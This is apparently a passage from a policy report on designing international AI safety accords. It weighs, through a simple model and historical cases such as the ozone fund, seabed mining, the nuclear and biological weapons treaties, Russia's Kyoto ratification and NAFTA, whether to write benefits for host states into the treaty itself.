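Some research supports the assumption that a treaty makes promises more reliable. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues from agricultural trade talks that institutions make a linkage more credible and therefore more effective. But treaty text alone does not guarantee delivery. Conconi's survey cites a comparison by Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir of 14 European Union trade agreements with 14 American ones. The European texts contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's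 mandate, and many of these were not legally enforceable, a pattern the three call "legal inflation". A treaty article promising AI assistance "as appropriate" could easily have a lower *p* than a fund that already holds money.

The example also assumes that outsiders get nothing. If a host expects to receive the benefit with probability *q* without joining, it joins only when *p* − *q* is at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, it stays out if *q* is above 0.1. Frontier states have commercial and diplomatic reasons to supply AI to non-members, and every such deal raises *q*. A politically linked package is especially vulnerable to this because no rule stops the states providing the benefits from helping outsiders.

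If the hosts are identical, either all of them join or none do, which is unrealistic. If their joining costs are instead 4, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 and 6, which keeps the average at 5, they join one by one as *p* passes 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. Each host that joins adds 2 − 2*p* to a frontier state's total, so with *s* = 0 that total is 6.6 at *p* = 0.55, with four hosts in, and 6 at *p* = 0.75, with all six. A self-interested payer would stop at four. That leaves out the hosts with the highest costs, which may well be the countries with the most data centres to inspect. If developers could move to whichever host remained outside, the first five memberships would be worth very little, and the payers would have to choose between paying for all six and paying for none.

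### Alliance bargains, 1860 to 1945

Testing whether linkage raises the chance of agreement requires data on failed negotiations as well as successful ones, but lists of treaties contain only the successes. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on failed talks over European military alliances and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade concessions with otherwise similar negotiations that did not. He found that offers of trade linkage substantially raised the probability of agreement between 1860 and 1945. In the dissertation behind this research, Poast estimates that an economic offer raised the probability by 36 percentage points on average.

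The dissertation's evidence on buffer states also bears on whether countries stay committed. These states lie between two rivals that have recently fought, which makes them risky allies because a partner may soon have to defend them. Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances, and their partners broke the terms opportunistically less often. The provisions may not explain the difference, because a country with valuable trade in a buffer state might have defended it without them.

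These results are the best available evidence for the claim that adding an economic benefit can rescue a security negotiation, but alliances differ from AI agreements. Most alliances had few members, and the governments offering trade usually wanted trade themselves, whereas a fund for Kavara's universities is mostly a cost to whoever pays. Matching can also adjust only for differences that the researcher has measured. Diplomats may be more willing to offer trade when they sense that a deal is close, in which case some of the 36 points reflects their good judgement about the negotiation rather than the effect of the offer.

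### Assistance in environmental treaties

Environmental treaties are closer to AI safety in that they often involve many countries in protecting something everyone enjoys. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues coded the texts of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts, and accounted for older treaties having had longer to attract members.

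| Treaty feature | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

The figure for developing countries means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4.6 to 12 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the estimate can't apply literally to every treaty, because one that would otherwise attract 100 countries would reach 748, and there are fewer than 200 states. It is best read as a description of how treaties with aid for poor countries differ from treaties without it. Those with aid include the big United Nations conventions on climate, desertification and the sea,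 whose negotiators wanted from the start for nearly every country to join.

The rest of the table shows that precise limits, such as a compute threshold in an AI accord, reduce membership. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries, but Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had them, and they accept that most may be nominal. Countries' willingness to file an annual report is weak evidence of how they would react to inspectors in a data centre. Treaties that set up their own secretariats may be more ambitious, which could explain the result for secretariats.

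Spilker and Koubi's study of 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 also found that aid for developing countries makes ratification more likely, according to *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this literature by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa. The study found that legally "hard" treaties deter ratification, as do constitutions that require a legislative supermajority. The United States, for example, requires a two-thirds Senate vote for treaties. These results give a frontier state a practical reason to keep benefits out of the accord, because a fund created by resolution or by an ordinary budget adds nothing to the treaty that legislators have to approve.

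### Funds with voluntary contributions

Assistance can range from a training manual to a billion dollars. Mohrenberg, Koubi and Bernauer (2019) studied funds specifically, using 154 countries' decisions on 178 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2011. Their data follow each country over time, so the analysis can account for income and other country characteristics, which a simple count of ratifications per treaty cannot.

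They expected a fund to make membership more attractive to countries that receive money and less attractive to those that pay. Overall, countries were more likely to join treaties that had a fund, and more likely still if contributions were voluntary or if only a selected group of members could receive money.

The finding on voluntary contributions fits the example with eight countries. Compulsory payments raise *p* for the hosts but also raise the cost to frontier states, which can refuse to join. A voluntary fund is easier for frontier states to accept but may pay out less than the hosts expect. Ratification data cannot show whether the hosts were later disappointed, because a country that joins counts as a success even if the money it expected never arrives.

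The researchers counted only funds that the treaty itself established. If a treaty said that its members "may establish" a fund, they recorded no fund. A treaty supported by generous money from an outside institution could therefore appear in the data as a treaty without a fund. The study is evidence for putting a fund in the treaty rather than having none there, but it doesn't show how either option compares with a separate fund alongside the treaty, which a parallel-track negotiator needs to know.

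### Selection effects

The main difficulty with all of these treaty studies is selection effects. A selection effect arises when the things being compared already differed before the treatment, so the comparison mixes those differences with any the treatment caused. A small invented dataset shows how large a selection effect can be.

In a hypothetical set of 200 treaties, negotiators sought worldwide membership for 40, and these average 120 ratifications each. The other 160 are technical and average 20. Assistance has no effect on whether any country ratifies. However, negotiators included it in 30 of the worldwide treaties and only 10 of the technical ones, because a worldwide treaty has to meet poor countries' needs. The treaties with assistance then average 95 ratifications, and those without it average about 26. A researcher who did not know which treaties were meant to be worldwide would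 wrongly conclude that assistance multiplies membership by 3.6.

Bernauer and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that treaties needing both rich and poor members are probably the most likely to offer assistance. A common remedy is to use a variable that affects whether a treaty offers assistance but is otherwise unrelated to ratification. They judged it impossible to find one for all eight of the design features they studied. They restricted the sample to treaties open to all countries and controlled for subject matter, which removes part of the difference between treaties with and without assistance. More persuasively, they repeated the analysis for different groups of countries and found that assistance had a stronger effect among the poorest 10% and the poorest 25%. If assistance were only a sign of treaties designed for worldwide membership, there would be less reason to expect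 a stronger effect among the countries that receive it.

That pattern is good evidence that benefits attract poor countries, even if the 648% figure greatly overstates the effect. It also makes the figures a poor guide to what would persuade the richer host states.

Countries also select themselves into treaties. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) argue in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* that before joining a binding treaty, democratic leaders consider the trouble they expect at home if they fail to comply. More generally, governments prefer treaties that require what they already planned to do. Bellelli and colleagues find that researchers often cannot tell whether a treaty requires anything beyond what its members would have done alone. A treaty may therefore have many members because the benefits worked or because it required little of them. The Kyoto Protocol had both assistance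 and wide membership, but it set emission targets only for a listed group of countries, so many others could join without taking on a target.

Perhaps the most important selection effect occurs before there is a treaty to ratify. In the worked example, the single treaty with a scope cost of 6 never comes into existence, so no list of treaties would include it. If the scope cost were 1, the treaty would exist, the reliable benefits would attract all six hosts, and a researcher would record another success for benefits written into the text. Ratification data therefore miss the cases in which a wide mandate drove the payers away, which is the danger the parallel-track design is meant to avoid. Bernauer and colleagues say that hard problems may stay off the agenda or fail in negotiation. Poast's alliance study is the exception because he also counted the negotiations that failed.

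### Legal links and political links

None of these studies separates legal from political linkage. Poast compares cases with offers to cases without them. The buffer-state analysis compares alliances that had trade provisions in the treaty with alliances that had none, rather than with alliances that had a separate trade deal. The two studies of assistance and funds examine only treaty texts, so they don't count promises made at press conferences or through other organisations.

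A deeper obstacle is that, as Bellelli and colleagues point out, every study they surveyed assumes that a country's decision on one treaty is independent of its decisions on others. They consider this reasonable in most cases but make an exception for the climate agreements, since a country had to join the framework convention before it could join the Kyoto Protocol. A parallel-track package would also be an exception, because it is designed to use the fund to persuade countries to accept the accord.

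Some indirect evidence on political linkage comes from the European Union's neighbours. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Schulze and Tosun of 25 countries outside the EU and 21 environmental agreements negotiated through a UN commission for the wider European region. The agreements did not promise EU aid or market access in return for ratification, but nearby countries that hoped to join the EU and depended on it economically were more willing to ratify than distant ones such as Tajikistan. Schulze and Tosun think they anticipated rewards. This suggests that expecting a reward can partly substitute for a legal rule that guarantees one. However, this is a favourable case, because candidates for EU membership must eventually adopt most EU environmental law anyway, and few benefits that an AI fund could offer would be as valuable as joining the EU.

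Expectations can also keep countries out of an agreement. Christina Schneider and Johannes Urpelainen studied the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 agreement on genetically modified organisms that the EU promoted and the United States opposed. They found that countries tended to follow whichever of the two they depended on more. If Washington and Beijing both backed a safety accord, the same dependence would help bring other countries in. If one of them opposed it, hosts that relied on that country for chips would have a strong reason to stay out, and a benefit fund would have to compete with the influence of their main supplier.

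## What happened when benefits were written into the treaty?

The histories of individual treaties fill some of the gaps in the ratification data. Negotiators have written benefits into treaties on ozone, the deep seabed, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Only the ozone treaty clearly attracted the members and achieved the results its founders wanted.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first version gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help. It also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from importing the chemicals from them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that these terms were not enough because the delay left open who would pay for the eventual switch, and a trade ban did little to a country that could make its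 own CFCs. By 1989, China had twelve CFC factories and India had four (Pfluger, 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008, so the treaty could fail without them.

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to a Multilateral Fund. It would have $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more as other countries joined (Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). The American share was a quarter, or $13.3 million a year. The fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", the extra money a country spends because of the treaty, which includes converting a refrigerator factory but not building a new road. Developing and developed countries have equal weight on the committee that runs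 the fund. If the members cannot reach consensus on the fund's policies, a decision needs a majority of each group.

The London meeting also rewrote Article 5. Under its fifth paragraph, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and the transfer of technology. The next two paragraphs, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), set out a procedure for cases where that help is inadequate. A developing country that has done all it practicably can, and still cannot meet its limits for this reason, may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members then take up the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until that meeting they may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country, but it cannot release itself from its limits.

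In London the Indian and Chinese delegates said only that they would recommend the amended text to their governments, though Pfluger writes that both countries signed that month. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. DeSombre credits the fund, and the order of events supports her, since the grace period and the trade ban had been part of the treaty since 1987 and neither country had joined. She also says the fund brought in Brazil, but the London attendance list shows that Brazil was already a member.

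The trade ban still mattered. Pfluger thinks the money and the threat of the ban worked together, and China and India responded to them differently. China's exporters wanted to keep their foreign markets, and its environment agency stood to gain staff and authority from running the projects. India's government was much less enthusiastic. Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses that officials could barely locate, and critics at home called the treaty "green imperialism". India joined because it saw no better way to get the technology and avoid sanctions.

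It is harder to credit the clause itself for China and India joining the Montreal Protocol, because the London Amendment that contained it took effect on 10 August 1992 (FCDO, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993), after both countries had joined. The members had already set up an interim fund from January 1991 by an ordinary conference decision (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/8*). The prospect of binding text probably reassured China and India, but when they joined they had a working fund and an agreed text that was not yet in force, which is close to the political linkage in a parallel-track package.

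Payments were uneven at first. At the members' meeting in November 1992, one speaker complained that a great many countries had failed to pay their contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. Payments later recovered. The Multilateral Fund has since made $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

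Paying for compliance also gave some countries a reason to delay it. A developing country could legally expand production during its grace period, knowing that the fund would later pay to convert the new plants. DeSombre describes how China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while China was building others. The fund's committee eventually refused to pay in such cases and excluded plants built after a cut-off date in 1995. An AI fund that paid host states to bring data centres under inspection would need a similar date, or it would reward them for building more data centres first.

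The mandate did grow. Many factories had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly affect ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes a further move from replacing refrigerants to "sustainable cooling", which includes energy efficiency and ways to cool buildings without air conditioning. Funding has not kept up. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the members had agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, and a technical panel had estimated that $1.2 billion or more would be needed for the new one.

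A frontier state worried that a treaty's scope will grow could take some comfort from how this one grew. The largest expansion required an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The growth also had little to do with benefit-sharing, because it began with a side effect of the treaty's own solution.

American officials had worried more about precedent. At first they opposed the fund because they expected developing countries to demand one in every later negotiation. The members added a paragraph declaring that the fund was "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues, but this did not prevent a precedent. DeSombre found that every major global environmental agreement negotiated over the following decade included aid for developing countries' compliance costs. The 1992 biodiversity convention also copied the link in Article 5 and made it more explicit.

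### Technology for seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers nearly everything governments do at sea, from fishing zones to the passage of warships. Part XI deals with minerals on the deep seabed, which it calls the common heritage of mankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and a public company called the Enterprise to mine on behalf of all countries.

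A private company that wanted a licence had to propose two sites and leave one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Under an annex to the convention, it also had to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved site could claim the same help. Member governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and guarantees.

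In July 1982 Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the convention. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, to limits on production, and to a review procedure that could have bound the United States to amendments its Senate had never approved. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. By November 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries. It was due to take effect a year later without most of the countries whose companies could mine the seabed and whose budgets were supposed to pay for the Enterprise.

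Diplomats avoided this with a second treaty, the 1994 agreement on implementing Part XI, which in fact rewrote it. The agreement removed the production limits, governments' obligation to finance the Enterprise, and the compulsory duty to transfer technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would instead have to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany joined within months, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997.

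The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified the convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012 opponents gathered 34 senators, just enough to block ratification. The original benefits clause, which had been gone for years, cannot explain all of this. Many opponents disliked the remaining royalties or any international authority over American companies. The United States also treats most of the convention's other rules as customary law, so it already has much of what membership would bring. In the eight-country example, this corresponds to a high *q*, the chance of getting the benefits without joining.

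After twelve years, removing the objectionable clause brought back most of the countries it had driven away, but not the United States, the most powerful of them. The Law of the Sea Convention functions with about 170 parties and without the United States, but an AI safety accord would need U.S. participation to work.

The package deal was also part of the trouble, because members could not accept the convention's navigation rules and leave out Part XI. Reagan accepted the navigation rules, which the US Navy wanted. Seabed mining hardly existed at the time, and by 2025 no company had begun it commercially under the Authority. The technology clause therefore drove away the treaty's largest potential contributor without any prospect of early benefits for poor countries.

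The Authority's mandate has stayed close to seabed minerals. To share the gains from deep-sea genetic material, governments negotiated a separate agreement, adopted in 2023, with its own institutions. The AI equivalent of the original Part XI would be a rule letting companies train frontier models only if they agreed to give some of their methods to an international laboratory, and American companies would probably fight it just as hard.

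### Why the nuclear bargain is a hybrid

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but it sets no amount or deadline.

The right mattered most to countries that could already use it. West Germany, Japan and Italy had or planned large nuclear industries and feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. They ratified only in 1975 and 1976. In the AI case, they resemble the chip suppliers and richer host states more than Kavara. They wanted assurance that the treaty would not interfere with their industries, and such an assurance costs a frontier state very little money.

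The treaty left inspections to an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that its help was not used for military purposes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency works. A conference of all its members, 178 at the time, elects 22 of the 35 countries on its board for two-year terms. The other 13 places go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board oversees the inspectors and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions itself.

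The same board oversees inspections and assistance, but they are funded differently. The regular budget, to which every member must contribute, covers inspections. Most assistance comes from a Technical Cooperation Fund, which relies on voluntary contributions. Members agree on a yearly target for the fund, which was around €90 million in the early 2020s. Article IV therefore gives a country a treaty right to cooperation in general, but not to any particular reactor or grant.

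This makes the arrangement a hybrid. The safety treaty contains the promise, as in a single-treaty design. But the IAEA, an older organisation with its own statute and membership, delivers most of the multilateral help, and voluntary payments fund it, as in separate tracks. The treaty and the IAEA have different members; Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it has received IAEA assistance for decades. Wasil and colleagues list this kind of assistance among the incentives for taking part in security agreements. It is a plausible reason to join the IAEA but a weak reason to join the treaty, because a country can receive the assistance without being a party to the treaty.

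About 190 countries have joined the treaty anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Security probably explains most of the membership, since a country that gives up the bomb wants its neighbours to do the same. Article IV made the bargain easier to defend at home. It lost some of its force in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against selling to countries without full inspections, and so gave a non-member much of what members had accepted inspections to get. (Whether peaceful assistance also helped some countries towards weapons is a separate dispute.)

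The IAEA has never had a narrow mandate, so it is a poor test of whether one can last. Its work covers cancer treatment, crops and water supplies as well as nuclear reactors and weapons. Developing countries on its board have often resisted more money for inspections unless assistance grew too. Still, the double mandate did not stop the inspectorate from getting stronger. After inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the board approved a model agreement in 1997 giving them wider access, although each country decides whether to accept it. Frontier states could tolerate a similar body if they accepted a yearly argument over the balance between inspections and assistance.

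### Biological weapons and a promise without an agency

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has a very similar clause. Article X gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. But the convention has no counterpart to the IAEA, so no agency is responsible for delivering the exchange or carrying out inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

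In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a protocol to fix this. The mandate covered both verification and Article X, which suited both sides. Most Western countries wanted declarations and site visits. Many developing countries wanted help with disease control and biotechnology, and some also wanted to end the export controls that a group of mainly Western suppliers applied to them. By spring 2001 the chairman had a complete text of about 200 pages, with chapters on both subjects.

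The United States rejected the protocol that July. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. They also worried about the effect on export controls, an objection that concerned Article X. The benefits chapter was therefore one of several objections, and a protocol on verification alone would very likely have failed too. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, so developing countries lost their cooperation measures along with the inspections.

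The convention's members have continued to link cooperation and verification since the protocol failed. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with both issues on its agenda. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one for cooperation under Article X and one to review advances in science, but could not reach consensus. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, and its final deadline is the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the convention, but he made no matching offer on cooperation. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate.

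Nearly 190 countries belong to the convention, so Article X did not deter many from joining. Joining is easy because members have to provide so little proof that they comply. The mandate has stayed narrow because the support office has only a few staff and little capacity to take on more. The convention passes both tests for an AI package on paper, but its members have no reliable way to know who is cheating.

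A treaty with a vague cooperation clause can still have inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers support for peaceful chemistry, and Wasil and colleagues count 193 members, all open to routine inspection. The American government and chemical industry backed these inspections, but in 2001 neither the government nor the drug companies wanted inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

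### What separates the ozone treaty from the others

| Treaty | What it promised | Who had to provide it | Did the providers want the treaty's goal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Compliance costs, from a fund with a stated budget | Rich governments | Yes | Nearly every country joined and complied; mandate grew to climate |
| Seabed | Mining technology and finance for the Enterprise | Mining companies and member governments | No, they wanted freer mining | Clause removed in 1994; United States still outside |
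| Nuclear | A right to peaceful use and open-ended help | Mostly voluntary donors | Yes | Nearly every country joined; double mandate from the start |
| Biological | The same, with no agency | Nobody in particular | Yes for the ban, divided over inspection | Nearly every country joined; no verification |

The providers' interests are the most important explanation. Rich countries feared for the ozone layer and knew that Chinese and Indian production could cancel out their own cuts, so their money in the fund bought something they valued. Their companies also gained. DeSombre points out that much of the money was spent on equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in developed countries, including some firms that made the substitutes. Under Part XI, rich countries would have paid to create a competitor to their own mining companies.

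Specific promises helped only where the providers were willing. The ozone and seabed promises were both precise. Recipients could rely on the ozone promise, but the seabed promise was easier to reject because companies could see exactly what they would have to hand over. The vague nuclear and biological clauses offended few governments but gave recipients little they could enforce.

The effect of the bill's size is harder to judge. The ozone fund was cheap, at $53 million a year among all the payers, but they could have afforded the Enterprise's first mine too. Control over later costs seems to have mattered more. The ozone fund's budget comes up for renewal every three years, and the voting rule lets the developed countries block an increase as a group. Under the original Part XI, a future conference could have changed the mining system over American objections.

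An AI accord could copy the ozone formula by paying only for what the accord requires. For Kavara, that would cover the inspectors' visits and the cost of moving its universities' chips to a monitored site. These payments would lower *c*, the cost of joining, without requiring the safety body to run a development programme. Computing time for the universities, or compensation for a haven's lost income, would have to come from somewhere else.

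Pfluger doubts that other treaties can repeat the ozone success, since few problems allow for both clearly defined payments and a credible trade threat. A credible trade threat may be easier to make with AI. China and India could defy the trade ban because CFCs are simple to make, but hardly any host state can make an advanced chip.

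## What happened when benefits were kept in separate instruments?

In other agreements, negotiators left the main treaty unchanged and put the incentive in a second text or left it unwritten. Two were bargains with a single country whose decision everyone else was waiting for, and they give the clearest evidence that a separate benefit can change what a government does. Four looser arrangements were easier to set up but achieved less.

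### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* gives the American share as 36.1% and the Russian share as 17.4%. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9% between them but only 46.5% without Russia, so Russia could stop the protocol from taking effect on its own.

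Ratifying the protocol would cost Russia very little. It only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had left them about 30% lower. Russia's prime minister promised ratification in September 2002, but two years later the country still had not ratified. Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said the protocol would doom Russia to poverty, and Putin joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats.

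The European Union was the Kyoto Protocol's main champion, and Russia needed to settle terms with it before joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which Russia had applied in 1993. They mainly disagreed over cheap gas for Russian industry. In January 2004 the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen told the German parliament that Russia seemed to want a political package rather than a formal link between the two issues. In DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto*, he described this as an attempt to get the EU to relax its trade demands. That April, Aslund (2004), a Russia specialist in Washington, publicly proposed that Russia ratify the protocol in exchange for a WTO deal with the EU.

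Russia and the EU signed a trade deal on 21 May 2004. Russia promised to raise industrial gas prices from about $30 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010. The Economist (2004) reported that the EU had originally wanted Russia to match export prices of over $100. Putin denied that the issues were linked but said the EU "has met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid*. The lower house approved the Kyoto Protocol in October by 334 votes to 73, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

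The timing suggests a bargain, and interviews provide better evidence of one. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, drew on 14 interviews in Moscow and Washington. An economist at the American group Environmental Defense told them the group had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-market gas prices. The EU made a very similar concession.

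Other explanations account for the timing less well. Russia could sell its unused emission allowances, but the American withdrawal removed the largest likely buyer. Estimates of the annual income fell from $4–35 billion in 2001 to $0.15–2 billion in 2004, so this motive was weakening when Russia ratified. Putin also wanted Russia to look like a responsible European power. Henry and Sundstrom give this motive a lot of weight but point out that he could have ratified much earlier if it had been decisive. Russian businesses and ministries were divided, which left the choice to him. Buchner and Dall’Olio (2004) also found that the president had the key role.

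The trade deal probably explains the timing of Russia's ratification better than the decision to ratify. Some observers thought Putin had favoured ratification all along and was delaying to get as much as he could in return. Russia also ratified long before it joined the WTO in 2012. After the deal, it still had to settle terms with the United States, Japan, China and others, according to *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), an announcement of the deal on a Dutch website. A government that considered ratification a sacrifice would probably have waited until its membership was secure.

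The EU had used a trade deal to secure Russia's ratification, which required no emission cuts. *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime* (Korppoo, 2008) describes how Russia responded when the next agreement seemed likely to require some. It resisted binding targets, asked for new incentives and redefined "legally binding" to exclude enforcement and penalties. It later refused a target for the protocol's second period, which began in 2013. Russia had also gained from delaying before the trade deal, when it used its position to win generous credit for the carbon its forests absorb (*A great ecological power in global climate policy?*, 2010). A safety accord that could not take effect without one particular host state or chip supplier would give that country the same reason to delay.

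### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine had much more to give up. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) lists what the government wanted settled before it gave up the warheads: its security afterwards, the value of the uranium inside them, and the cost and conditions of destroying the missiles and bombers. Ukraine and Russia reached a deal on their own in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately, and the United States then took a more direct part.

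The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Its annex, published as the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), matched Russian and Ukrainian deliveries. Within ten months, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. Two hundred warheads were about a tenth of the strategic arsenal in Ukraine, so neither government had to trust the other with much at first. Ukrainian officials would watch the warheads being dismantled. The United States advanced Russia $60 million against later payments for Russian uranium and promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling.

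The security assurances came later. The United States and Russia would give them only after START I, a treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic arms, had taken effect and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Ten days after the signing, President Kravchuk (1994) asked the Ukrainian parliament to drop its reservations about giving up the weapons. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The same day, START I took effect and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which contained the assurances.

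The exchange went largely to plan. The last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. The public statement gave the timing only as the shortest possible time, but another document from the National Security Archive gives a period of 28½ months, which ended within days of that date. The package also included letters between the presidents. Pifer thinks the process worked partly because the three governments were willing to keep some commitments private. Ukraine received its fuel and the dismantling aid, and by the end of the decade it was among the largest recipients of American assistance.

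The assurances failed when Russia, which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal for promises* (2025) faults the other signatories for not doing enough to stop Russia, though they had promised little. They were to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The text set no penalty for a conventional attack, and Russia can veto council action.

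Ukrainian officials could count the fuel they received and withhold the next batch of warheads if a delivery was late. The security assurances had no end date, and by the time Russia broke them, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

The package very likely made Ukraine's disarmament quicker and more orderly. The deal without the United States failed in September, and the deal with American money and involvement succeeded in January. Ukraine might still have disarmed eventually without the package. Its government had repeatedly said it would, Moscow controlled the launch codes, and keeping the weapons would have damaged relations with the West. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up theirs with much less bargaining.

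### NAFTA and the American Congress

The United States had done the most to promote the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but it was the hardest government to bring in. George H. W. Bush signed the agreement with Canada and Mexico in December 1992, just before he left office. His successor, Bill Clinton, had promised during the campaign not to send it to Congress until his administration had dealt with the environment, workers' rights and import surges, as he recalled in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1993). Clinton's budget director, Leon Panetta, said the agreement lacked the votes to pass, especially without side agreements, according to the Heritage Foundation's *NAFTA and the Side Agreements*.

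Changing NAFTA's main text would have allowed the United States, Canada and Mexico to reopen points they had already conceded, so they negotiated separate agreements on labour and the environment, which Clinton signed in September 1993. These mostly required each country to enforce its own laws. A panel could investigate a persistent failure to do so, impose a fine and ultimately let another member raise tariffs, as the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the NAFTA Side Agreements* explains. *The NAFTA Side Agreements* (2010), a law review article, calls the agreements' wider goals "largely aspirational".

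Congress did not formally vote on the side agreements. However, the *North American Free Trade Agreement Implementation Act (1993)* let NAFTA take effect with another country only if that country also brought the side agreements into force with the United States. This put the legal link in an American statute and left the trade treaty as Bush had signed it. A frontier state could likewise pass a law that ties its ratification of the AI safety accord to a second instrument.

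The House of Representatives approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200, so 17 changed votes would have defeated it. The side agreements may well have won that many, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other concessions. Clinton also sent Congress deals with Mexico on citrus, sugar and border funding, which mattered to particular districts. Most House Democrats still voted against NAFTA, and the unions continued to oppose it.

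Environmental groups disagreed about whether to accept such bargains. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee studied the positions 32 of them took on American trade agreements from 2002 to 2023. Groups with close ties to intergovernmental organisations were more likely to support a deal with environmental clauses, because those organisations could supply evidence of violations and help press for action. Groups without such ties tended to oppose the same deal, regardless of its enforcement clauses. Developing countries may similarly judge an AI fund by whether they could find out that a donor had fallen behind on its contributions and do anything about it.

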